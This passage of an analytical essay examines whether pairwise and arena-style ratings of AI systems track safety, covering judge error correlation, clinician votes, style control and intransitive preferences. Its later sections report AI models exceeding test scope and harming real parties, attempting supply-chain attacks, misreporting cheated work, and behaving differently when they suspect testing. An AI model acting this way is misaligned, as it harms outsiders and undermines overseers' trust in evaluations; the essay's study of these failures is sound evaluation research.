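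The premise is doubtful for agent safety, because recognising a danger and avoiding it are different abilities. An agent may know that deleting shared files is risky and do it anyway to finish the task. Cedar, the agent that does nothing, may not know which commands are dangerous, yet a high safety score would give it a lot of influence over the other agents' scores.

Outside safety, there is some evidence that models that give better answers are also better judges. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 language models by the quality of their answers, and again by how well their verdicts on other models' answers matched GPT-4o's. The rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on another, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures exclude more than half of the pairs, because GPT-4o contradicted itself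 on them when the two answers were swapped. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. GPT-4o also graded the answers, so a model that resembled GPT-4o would have done well in both rankings. The paper uses "alignment" to mean giving helpful answers that follow instructions, which is much broader than safety. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that better answerers were usually better judges, but describes its comparisons across datasets as too little evidence to settle the question.

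An evaluator can also estimate how reliable judges are without looking at their own conduct. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a number for how sharply each judge's verdicts separate strong systems from weak ones. A judge whose verdicts are close to random then has little influence on the ranking. This method doesn't assume that well-behaved judges are more reliable, but a judge may still look unreliable if it is the only one to notice a danger.

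### Fifteen models and a hidden answer key

For their test with known answers, Chang and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They chose 15 models whose accuracy ranged from 31% to 84%. The judges saw two models' choices and picked one, without being given a constitution or the answer key. If both models had chosen the same option, the comparison counted as a tie.

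The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order and 12 in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was therefore about 0.77. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Random rankings average 0, and about one in 200,000 would do this well.

Beating a random order is an easy standard, though. Much of the overall agreement comes from the six least accurate models, which all ranked below the other nine. Among those nine, tau was only about 0.39, and they accounted for 11 of the 12 misordered pairs. Kimi K2, for example, had the third-highest accuracy, 76%, but ranked eighth, behind Llama 4 Scout with 57%.

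The test also provides very little evidence on whether better models deserve more weight as judges. The final weights ran only from 0.048 to 0.076, and equal weights would have been 0.067, so EigenTrust was almost a plain average. *CoEval* (2026) has more direct evidence that weighting can help. In a similar check of 13 models on science and reasoning questions, a plain average of the judges' results gave a tau of 0.76. Giving more weight to questions that separated the models, and to judges that agreed with the panel, raised it to 0.87. But the judges' weights depended on their agreement with other judges, not on how well they answered the questions themselves.

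The ranking probably works because models that can solve a question all choose the correct option, while models that are guessing often choose different ones. A judge tends to favour the answer it would have given, so models that agree with many judges are usually the accurate ones. Agreement stops being a good sign of accuracy when the models make the same mistakes.

### Checks on kindness

Kindness has no answer key, so Chang and colleagues looked for indirect checks. Seven people, including some of the researchers, compared the answers of eight models using the kindness constitution. Each person judged about 50 scenarios on eight criteria, giving about 400 verdicts. The researchers calculated how each person and each AI judge would divide trust among the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their shares. This distance, which can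 range from 0 to 2, averaged 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and an AI judge. The researchers conclude that the models approximate people's judgements about as well as people approximate one another's.

The average distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so people were closer to the AI judges than to one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because fifty scenarios give a noisy estimate of a person's views, and noise pushes two people's estimates further apart. A judge that trusted all eight models equally might also be closer to most people than they are to each other, simply by being in the middle. The people did disagree, since their fitted lenses pointed in very different directions.

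Chang and colleagues also rated five models for kindness on three sets of scenarios. The sets included AIRiskDilemmas, which consists of moral dilemmas that a language model wrote, and OpenAssistant, which contains requests that volunteers made to chatbots.

| Scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskReddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
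| AIRiskDilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| OpenAssistant | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

The paper calls the scores relatively consistent, which seems generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three datasets, but GPT-4.1 fell from third on r/AskReddit to last on both AIRiskDilemmas and OpenAssistant. Grok 4 scored 91 points higher on OpenAssistant than on r/AskReddit. Compared with the order on r/AskReddit, two of the ten pairs of models changed places on AIRiskDilemmas and three on OpenAssistant. Rewording the constitution changed the scores less. When five models each wrote a version of a constitution for conservatism, the standard deviation of a model's score across the versions was at most 16 points.

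A model's instructions can greatly affect its score. In another experiment, five models each answered with no persona and with each of four personas (utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). Differences between the models' average scores explained 21% of the variance in kindness scores. The other 79% came from differences between versions of the same model. Chang and colleagues attribute this 79% to the personas, but it also includes differences in how the models responded to the same persona. Such a rating therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, which for an agent would include whatever the company deploying it has written into the prompt.

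The closest thing to a known answer about values came from a model that other researchers had trained on a constitution for being loving. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 1426 on that constitution, the lowest of six. The trained version scored 1573, and a version with the constitution in its prompt scored 1579. EigenBench evidently detects a large, deliberate change in the expected direction. But the judges may have been responding to loving language, and the test doesn't show whether either version would treat people any better when carrying out tasks for them.

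### Rankings from five benchmarks

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested much more thoroughly whether pairwise verdicts recover a known order. They used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). They ranked 10 to 27 models on each. They removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that the judges saw written answers that differed in style. Five AI models, each judging alone, chose which of two answers they were more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry fit turned each judge's verdicts into a ranking.

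With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. For comparison, Remeli and Hardt also asked each judge to label single answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without the key. The table gives Kendall's tau against the true accuracy ranking, averaged over all five benchmarks and for SimpleQA alone, which was the hardest benchmark for most of the judges.

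| Judge | Average, pairwise | Average, single labels | SimpleQA, pairwise | SimpleQA, single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

For the three stronger judges, comparing had no clear advantage over labelling on average. It helped most when the questions were too hard for the judge. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions, yet its comparisons gave a tau of 0.56, against 0.24 for its labels. Labels from phi-4 put about three quarters of the pairs of models in the wrong order, largely because it marked models as wrong when they had declined to answer. Its comparisons did better, but their tau of 0.16 was not much better than chance.

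The exception is gemma-3-27b-it, whose labels ranked the models better than its comparisons did on SimpleQA. It was far too lenient, marking 91% of attempted answers as correct, but the few it marked wrong came mostly from the least accurate models. A bad judge can produce a good ranking if its mistakes happen to favor the more accurate models, but an evaluator without an answer key couldn't tell that this had happened.

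In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. These comparisons alone still gave a tau of 0.68, against 0.80 for the full set. Part of the reason is that weaker models tended to repeat themselves more often after their final answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo, and judges disliked it. In an experiment on pairs with no echo, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding repetition to that answer lowered the figure to 29%, and adding it to the other answer raised it to 81%. Where exactly one answer was right, echo made no clear difference.

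The judges were therefore relying partly on a superficial cue that correlated with accuracy. A safety judge may similarly reward an agent for asking before it acts, which improves the ranking as long as careful agents ask more often. This cue stops helping once developers train agents to ask questions to please judges. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

### From exam questions to safety

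A judge who can't answer an exam question may still find the right answer more plausible than a wrong one. Such judgments are enough to rank agents, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose the agent Birch behaves more safely than the agent Alder on 60 of 100 tasks, and less safely on the other 40. A judge who is right 71% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will give Birch about 54 wins. Birch still leads, and more tasks would make the lead clearer.

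Now suppose the judge makes the same number of errors, 29, but all of them favour Alder, perhaps because Alder writes more reassuring reports. Birch wins only 31 comparisons and Alder wins 69. The judge is still right 71% of the time, but the ranking is wrong, and adding more tasks would only make the evaluator more confident in it. Whether the results of a hidden-answer test on exam questions apply to safety depends largely on which kind of error judges make about safety.

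*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closest to testing whether judges can recover the right order without an answer key. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged pairs of chatbot answers. On pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, they were right 92% of the time on average. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences collected for safety training, they averaged 71%. When one judge was wrong on those 300 pairs, another was wrong too in 72% of cases. A majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly less often than the average judge.

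The correlation between the judges' errors on the safety pairs was 0.60. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth no more than 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7 independent ones. This figure describes how much random error averages out. It doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

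PKU-SafeRLHF records people's preferences about helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the 71% may not measure judgement of safety alone. The labels are also human opinions, and if a label is wrong and all three judges are right, the calculation counts this as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels on RewardBench barely changed the correlation for a group of smaller models, but a consistent bias in the labels could still distort it.

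Other studies also find that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Better judges may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect, because when all the judges miss the same danger, their verdicts agree and the margins of error look small.

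Adding weaker judges can make the majority more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the majority's accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 67% to 71%. The small models were less accurate, but they made different mistakes. A method like EigenTrust could reduce this benefit, since it gives less weight to judges whose own answers the group rates poorly.

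AI judges can still agree with people on most safety labels. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently labelled 160 agent trajectories as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128 of them. GPT-5.4 gave the same label as the people on 109 of those 128, or 85%. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's safety labels matched a manual check in 90% of 300 conversations that included images. Both results are for labels of single trajectories or conversations, and neither shows whether the judge's errors consistently favoured certain systems, which matters more for a ranking than overall accuracy.

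Even when the overall order is good, it may be unreliable for systems that are close together. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they put these back for GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But tau can stay high even when close systems are in the wrong order, because it counts every pair equally and most pairs in a long list are far apart. If a ranking of ten agents swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every agent is in the wrong place and an evaluator would choose the wrong one as safest, but tau is still 0.78.

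## Does the preferred system turn out to be the safer one?

In the tests with hidden answer keys, judges chose the answer they thought was correct, and their choices were checked against the key. Voters in public arenas judge more loosely, choosing whichever answer or run they think is better. Two studies from 2026 can be used to check whether the resulting ratings also indicate safety, because each collected general preferences and separate safety measures on the same systems. Both studies used written answers, and their voters were not asked which answer was safer.

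### Clinicians' votes beside their safety scores

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Preferred, Not Safer* that clinicians' preference is a poor proxy for safety. They used votes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. A clinician reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, picks the better one, and scores each from −2 to +2 on several criteria. One criterion is harmlessness, meaning that the answer avoids dangerous recommendations, and a score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure. The data cover 26,804 comparisons of 13 models by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

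The table lists the 12 models for which they published scores. Five of them also had to interpret images of heart traces (ECGs).

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | no |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | yes |
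| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | no |
| Qwen VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | yes |

Clinicians ranked GPT-OSS 120B first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second, but GPT-OSS had the highest failure rate of any model, two and a half times Gemini's. If the preference scores are ordinary Bradley-Terry strengths, clinicians would pick GPT-OSS over Gemini only 52% of the time, so the votes barely separate two models with very different failure rates. The mismatch is larger for Llama 3.3 70B, which had one of the lowest failure rates and the best average harmlessness score, yet would lose to GPT-OSS 79% of the time under the same assumption.

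Elhassan and colleagues report correlations of about −0.6 between preference and harmlessness failures across all the models. The meaning of that figure depends on how they coded preference. If they used the preference score, preferred models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's title. If they used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models failed more often. The published scores support neither reading and give a correlation of −0.06, whether computed on the values or on their ranks. The thirteenth model, which is missing from the paper's list, can't account for the difference, because the rank correlation would be between about −0.26 and 0.17 wherever that model ranked.

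A correlation near zero is weak evidence that preference doesn't track safety, because the models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians marked 24.4% of answers about ECGs as harmlessness failures, but only 1.4% of answers about reproductive health. An average model that drew half its questions from each field would fail about 13% of the time, and one that drew only reproductive health questions would look nine times safer. All five models that read ECGs have failure rates of about 15% or more. Differences in questions affect the preference scores less, since each comparison is between two answers to the same question. Among the seven models that saw no images, the rank correlation between preference and failures is 0.21, but seven models are too few to conclude anything, and they may also have answered different questions. Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading the failure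 rates as a direct comparison of models.

The failure rates themselves are uncertain too. Elsewhere the paper gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short case descriptions and 37% for long ones, although no listed model failed more than 18% of the time. It doesn't explain how these figures fit together.

### Which answer did the same clinician call safer?

Single comparisons are a cleaner test because both answers respond to the same question. For 5,168 of them, Elhassan and colleagues had complete scores from the clinician who voted. They report how often the preferred answer scored worse than the rejected one, which they call a contradiction, and how often it scored no better. The difference between these two rates is the share of equal scores.

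| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that between 39% and 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, "carry no positive safety signal". Nearly all of those votes are on pairs with equal scores. If both answers are harmless, the clinician has to choose on some other ground, which is not a failure of the vote. When the harmlessness scores differed, the clinician preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, the clinician preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These results seem to support preference votes more than they undermine them.

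The agreement between votes and safety scores is probably overstated, because the same person gave both. A clinician who already likes an answer may score it higher on everything, or adjust the scores to justify the choice. Having a second clinician score the answers without voting would have removed this problem. The five-step scale also hides differences, and two equally dangerous answers count as equal.

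The paper then tests how well two models predict the votes, one from safety scores (accuracy and harmlessness) and the other from what it calls surface features (length, clarity and completeness). Its measure of fit is 0 when the features are no help and 1 when they predict every vote with certainty. The result is 0.551 for safety scores alone, 0.588 for surface features alone, and 0.731 for all features together. The reported shares, 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface features, are the first two figures each divided by their sum.

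The safety scores and surface features overlap heavily, so those shares don't represent two separate influences of equal size. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the fit by 0.18, from 0.551 to 0.731, while adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The two groups mostly predict the same variation in the votes. Completeness is also hard to call a surface feature, because leaving the signs of a heart attack out of an answer about chest pain makes it both incomplete and dangerous. Of the three surface features, only length is clearly separate from clinical quality, and the paper doesn't report how well length alone predicts the votes.

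Refusals and advice to seek urgent care predicted almost nothing about which answers clinicians preferred. But each appeared in under 2% of answers, for both short and long case descriptions, so the study can't show how clinicians would judge a model that often declined to answer. Agents have to choose between stopping and going ahead much more often.

### How a judge can be right each time and still rank badly

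Clinicians in the study almost always preferred the answer they thought less harmful, yet the most preferred model had the most failures. Differences in the questions each model answered may fully explain this, but it could also happen if every model answered the same questions, because a vote doesn't record how much better the winning answer was.

Suppose a judge compares two agents, Alder and Birch, on 100 tasks and always picks the safer run. On 70 tasks, Alder's conduct deserves a safety score of 2 and Birch's deserves a 1. On the other 30, Alder does serious damage and deserves a −2, while Birch again deserves a 1. Alder wins 70 comparisons to 30, which puts it 147 Elo points ahead, even though it did serious damage on 30 tasks and Birch did none.

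In this example, asking "which is safer?" instead of "which is better?" does not change the result. The judge answered the safety question correctly. The rating is wrong because it gives 70 small advantages more weight than 30 disasters.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction that reverses any vote in which the clinician gave the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. Judging by the contradiction rates, this would reverse at most about 6% of the votes, though they report that it changes the models' ranking considerably. It would not change the result for Alder and Birch, since none of those votes contradicts the scores. The correction also requires a safety score for every answer, and an evaluator with those scores could directly report how often each system fails.

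### Do models become safer as their ratings rise?

*RSI Arena*, in which many votes on chat answers were for "both are bad", also allows a comparison over time. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, under instructions that did not mention safety. Visitors voted on the chat models' answers, not on how the agents trained them. Each agent then received the conversations and votes involving its own model and had three more days to improve it. Visitors then voted on the new versions.

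The two rounds had separate ratings, so the researchers measured how far each model's rating was from that of NVIDIA Instruct, an unchanged model that took part in both. They also ran two safety tests before and after. In StrongREJECT, an AI judge scores how much useful help a model gives with 313 harmful requests, from 0 to 100. FORTRESS measures the risk in answers to 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Lower scores are safer on both tests.

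| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 12.2 to 1.2 | 32.4 to 38.0 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 0.0 to 0.0 | 17.9 to 17.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | 2.6 to 24.5 | 43.0 to 43.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +60 | 31.4 to 24.3 | 36.2 to 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45 | 43.6 to 36.2 | 53.2 to 51.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | +10 | 34.4 to 32.9 | 55.3 to 55.9 |
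| GLM-5.3 | +9 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 34.8 to 29.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 1.2 to 0.6 | 57.3 to 49.2 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 18.9 to 15.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 1.2 to 0.3 | 23.1 to 33.0 |

The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters while its harmful-help score rose ninefold. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points, and its harmful-help score fell by nine tenths. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between rating gains and changes in harmful help is −0.26, so models that gained more tended slightly to become safer. The correlation for FORTRESS is 0.27, in the opposite direction. Neither correlation is large enough to distinguish from chance, which with ten models would require a size above about 0.65.

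In the MiniMax case, the agent reported that it trained on its model's own answers to public chat prompts and mathematics problems, not on the votes. Something in that process apparently weakened the refusals, but the record doesn't support blaming the votes. The 68-point difference is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for NVIDIA Instruct's first-round rating runs from 990 to 1,200. The case does show that a model can become much more willing to help with harmful requests without seeming any worse to voters.

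The likely reason is that voters seldom made requests that would test a model's safety. They asked mostly for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and help with mathematics. A model's explanation of a tax form doesn't show whether it would help build a weapon, and rewording the question put to voters wouldn't change that. The same problem arises when agents are compared on office tasks in which nothing gives the agent a reason to exceed its authority.

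The first round supports the same conclusion. Ratings had almost no rank correlation with harmful help (−0.03). On FORTRESS, the preferred models tended to be riskier, but the correlation of 0.55 was still below the threshold. Refusals may explain part of that correlation. The Step-trained model had the lowest FORTRESS risk of the ten, but it refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts in the same test, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct. Voters ranked the Step-trained model ninth.

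### Length, formatting and style control

Voters in *RSI Arena* favored longer answers. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some agents noticed this pattern in their votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training answers to produce more text. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of words) to 508.

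Longer answers are often better, so this is not simply a bias. A 61-token answer to a serious question probably leaves something out. But an evaluator would like to know how two models would compare if their answers looked alike, and style control tries to estimate that. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

r_A and r_B are the ratings before conversion to the 400-point scale. The four z's describe how the answers differ in length, list items, headers and bold text. Each is the difference between A and B divided by their total, so that 300 tokens against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200, then rescaled so that a typical difference is about 1. The γ's are the weights voters seem to give these features. The fit estimates both these weights and the ratings from the votes.

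In the first round, the weight for length was 0.17, so a typical advantage in length was worth about 29 Elo points. List items were worth 51 and bold text 39. In the second round, length rose to 68 points and bold text fell to zero. The adjusted rating counts only the wins that style doesn't explain. In the first round, this adjustment lowered NVIDIA Instruct, which wrote long and heavily formatted answers, by 88 points. It raised the terse DeepSeek-trained model by 91, though that model still came last.

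Style control can change the results a great deal. Without it, the DeepSeek-trained model would have narrowed its gap to NVIDIA Instruct by 305 points between the rounds instead of 172. For the MiniMax-trained model, style control reduces the gain from 97 points to 68, but the adjusted figure is no more useful than the unadjusted one as a warning about harmful requests.

Style control corrects for only four features of style that a program can count, not for a confident tone, flattery or a reassuring summary. Its weights are estimated from votes, not from an experiment that lengthened answers without changing their content. If better models also tend to write more, the fit can't reliably separate the effect of their writing style from the effect of their quality. The 95% interval for the first-round length weight runs from slightly below zero to 0.37, so those votes alone are consistent with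 length having no effect once formatting is accounted for. A model's median answer length still had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its style-controlled rating, only slightly lower than the 0.78 without the control.

Controlling for length creates a worse problem for safety, because caution adds length. A warning about drug interactions makes an answer longer, and so does an agent's list of the files it is about to delete. A length control would take away some of the credit for both, but it would not penalize an agent that writes only "all files safely backed up" when it has backed up nothing.

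### What a judge of agents cannot see

A chatbot's answer is all on the page, but an agent's trajectory may record an action without its consequences.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. A judge who looked only at the simulated network and the retrieved data could have preferred one of those nine runs to a run that stayed within scope and failed.

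Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. In the re-creations, it frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A judge who accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated would have excused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

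An agent's own report can also mislead a judge. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes two days of tests on Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, in programming tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of them was so plausible that the author first suspected the grader was wrong. The code contained different numbers from the ones the model claimed to have used. An expert skimming the runs nearly missed this, so a voter comparing two polished reports will probably miss it.

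### Behaviour that changes under testing

Even a judge who sees everything an agent does in a test doesn't see how it behaves outside the test, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model didn't necessarily behave differently in those cases, but evaluators have very little evidence of how it behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it.

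Anthropic has looked for cases where a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that an AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed Anthropic's test transcripts. The investigator found evidence linking test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot even roughly correct a safety result for test awareness.

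Other evidence shows that agents can behave either better or worse when they treat a situation as a test or simulation. When peralice added one line telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Mythos 5, by contrast, seems to have behaved worse when it concluded that its targets were simulated.

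In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use at OpenAI, using long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it something false about the purpose made them worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that often guessed the purpose wrongly. Some conduct that looks unsafe in a test may therefore come from an agent trying to do well at something the test doesn't measure.

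The effect of being tested won't cancel out of pairwise ratings in practice, as the two Fable models show. It would cancel if testing improved every agent's chances by the same factor, because only the differences between ratings matter. Suppose a judge always spots the shortcut and prefers the run without it, and only comparisons in which exactly one model took the shortcut are counted. At the shortcut rates without the extra line, Fable 5.2 would lead Fable 5.1 by about 160 Elo points, and at the rates with the line, it would lead by about 470. The gap widens because one model reacted more to the line than the other, even though neither model changed and both received identical instructions each time, as CoArena's rules require.

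Comparing agents during real use would avoid some of this, and Arena's agent leaderboard already uses signals from users' own sessions. But two agents rarely get the same real task under the same conditions, and after one agent deletes a folder, the other can't be tested on the same folder to compare the harm.

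## What happens when preferences run in a circle?

Even if a judge can pick the safer of any two agents, there may be no safest agent among three. Suppose that on every task, agents A, B and C rank as follows on three kinds of harm, where 1 is the safest.

| Agent | Privacy | Destructive actions | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The judge compares agents on privacy, destructive actions and deception, and prefers whichever agent is better on two of the three. A beats B on privacy and destructive actions, B beats C on privacy and deception, and C beats A on destructive actions and deception, so the judge's preferences are intransitive.

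If each pair meets on 100 tasks, every agent wins 100 comparisons and loses 100. Because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each agent's total wins, all three get the same rating. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, when A actually wins every time. More tasks would not change this. Checking Ford's condition would not reveal the problem either, because the circle provides a chain of wins from every agent to every other.

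A three-way tie is a reasonable overall summary, since each agent is best on one harm and worst on another. But it doesn't help a company choosing only between A and B, and it doesn't show that A is the most deceptive of the three.

The preferences run in a circle because the judge counts harms and ignores their size. A judge who gave every trajectory a total harm score and preferred the lower total could not produce a circle, because the scores can always be ranked from lowest to highest.

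### Real circles and accidental ones

Circles can also appear when every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges each care about a different kind of harm. The privacy judge ranks the agents A, B, C, the judge of destructive actions ranks them C, A, B, and the deception judge ranks them B, C, A. If the evaluator pools their votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The mathematician Condorcet studied this problem in elections in the 1780s, and it can arise whenever members of a group have different priorities.

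Other circles are accidents of sampling. If three agents are equally good and each pair meets once, there are eight possible sets of results, and two of them are circles, so a quarter of such trials will look intransitive. Unequal agents produce accidental circles too. In the earlier worked example, which fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, A beats B and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, and A beats C at 4 to 1. With one verdict per pair, the chances of the two possible circles are

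A beats B, B beats C, C beats A: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45

B beats A, C beats B, A beats C: 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45

Circles in the two directions together make up about 18% of trials. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions are equally likely because the odds around any loop multiply to 1. So if evaluators find many more circles running one way than the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the three-harm example, all the circles run the same way.

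### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Because verdicts vary, statisticians define transitivity using probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the chance that A beats B, and suppose that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C).

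The three-harm circle violates both conditions. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, and it also requires P(A, C) to have the exact value determined by P(A, B) and P(B, C). In the earlier verdicts, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, all by 60 to 30. Those verdicts are strongly transitive but still don't fit the model.

The strong condition matters to evaluators who save money by comparing every system with a single baseline. If it holds and A wins at least half its comparisons with B, then A does at least as well as B against any third system, so every baseline gives the same order. If the condition fails, the ranking can depend on the baseline. In the three-harm example, C comes first if A is the baseline, A comes first if B is, and B comes first if C is.

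### How often do AI judges go in circles?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two AI judges compare chatbots' answers to the varied instructions in the AlpacaEval test. The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models were intransitive. For GPT-4-Turbo, the share was 4.0% when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% however far apart they were, not much below the 25% expected from coin flips. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the answers.

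Order bias doesn't explain all the circular preferences, because GPT-4-Turbo also had them on some instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the order bias but produced more intransitive preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse.

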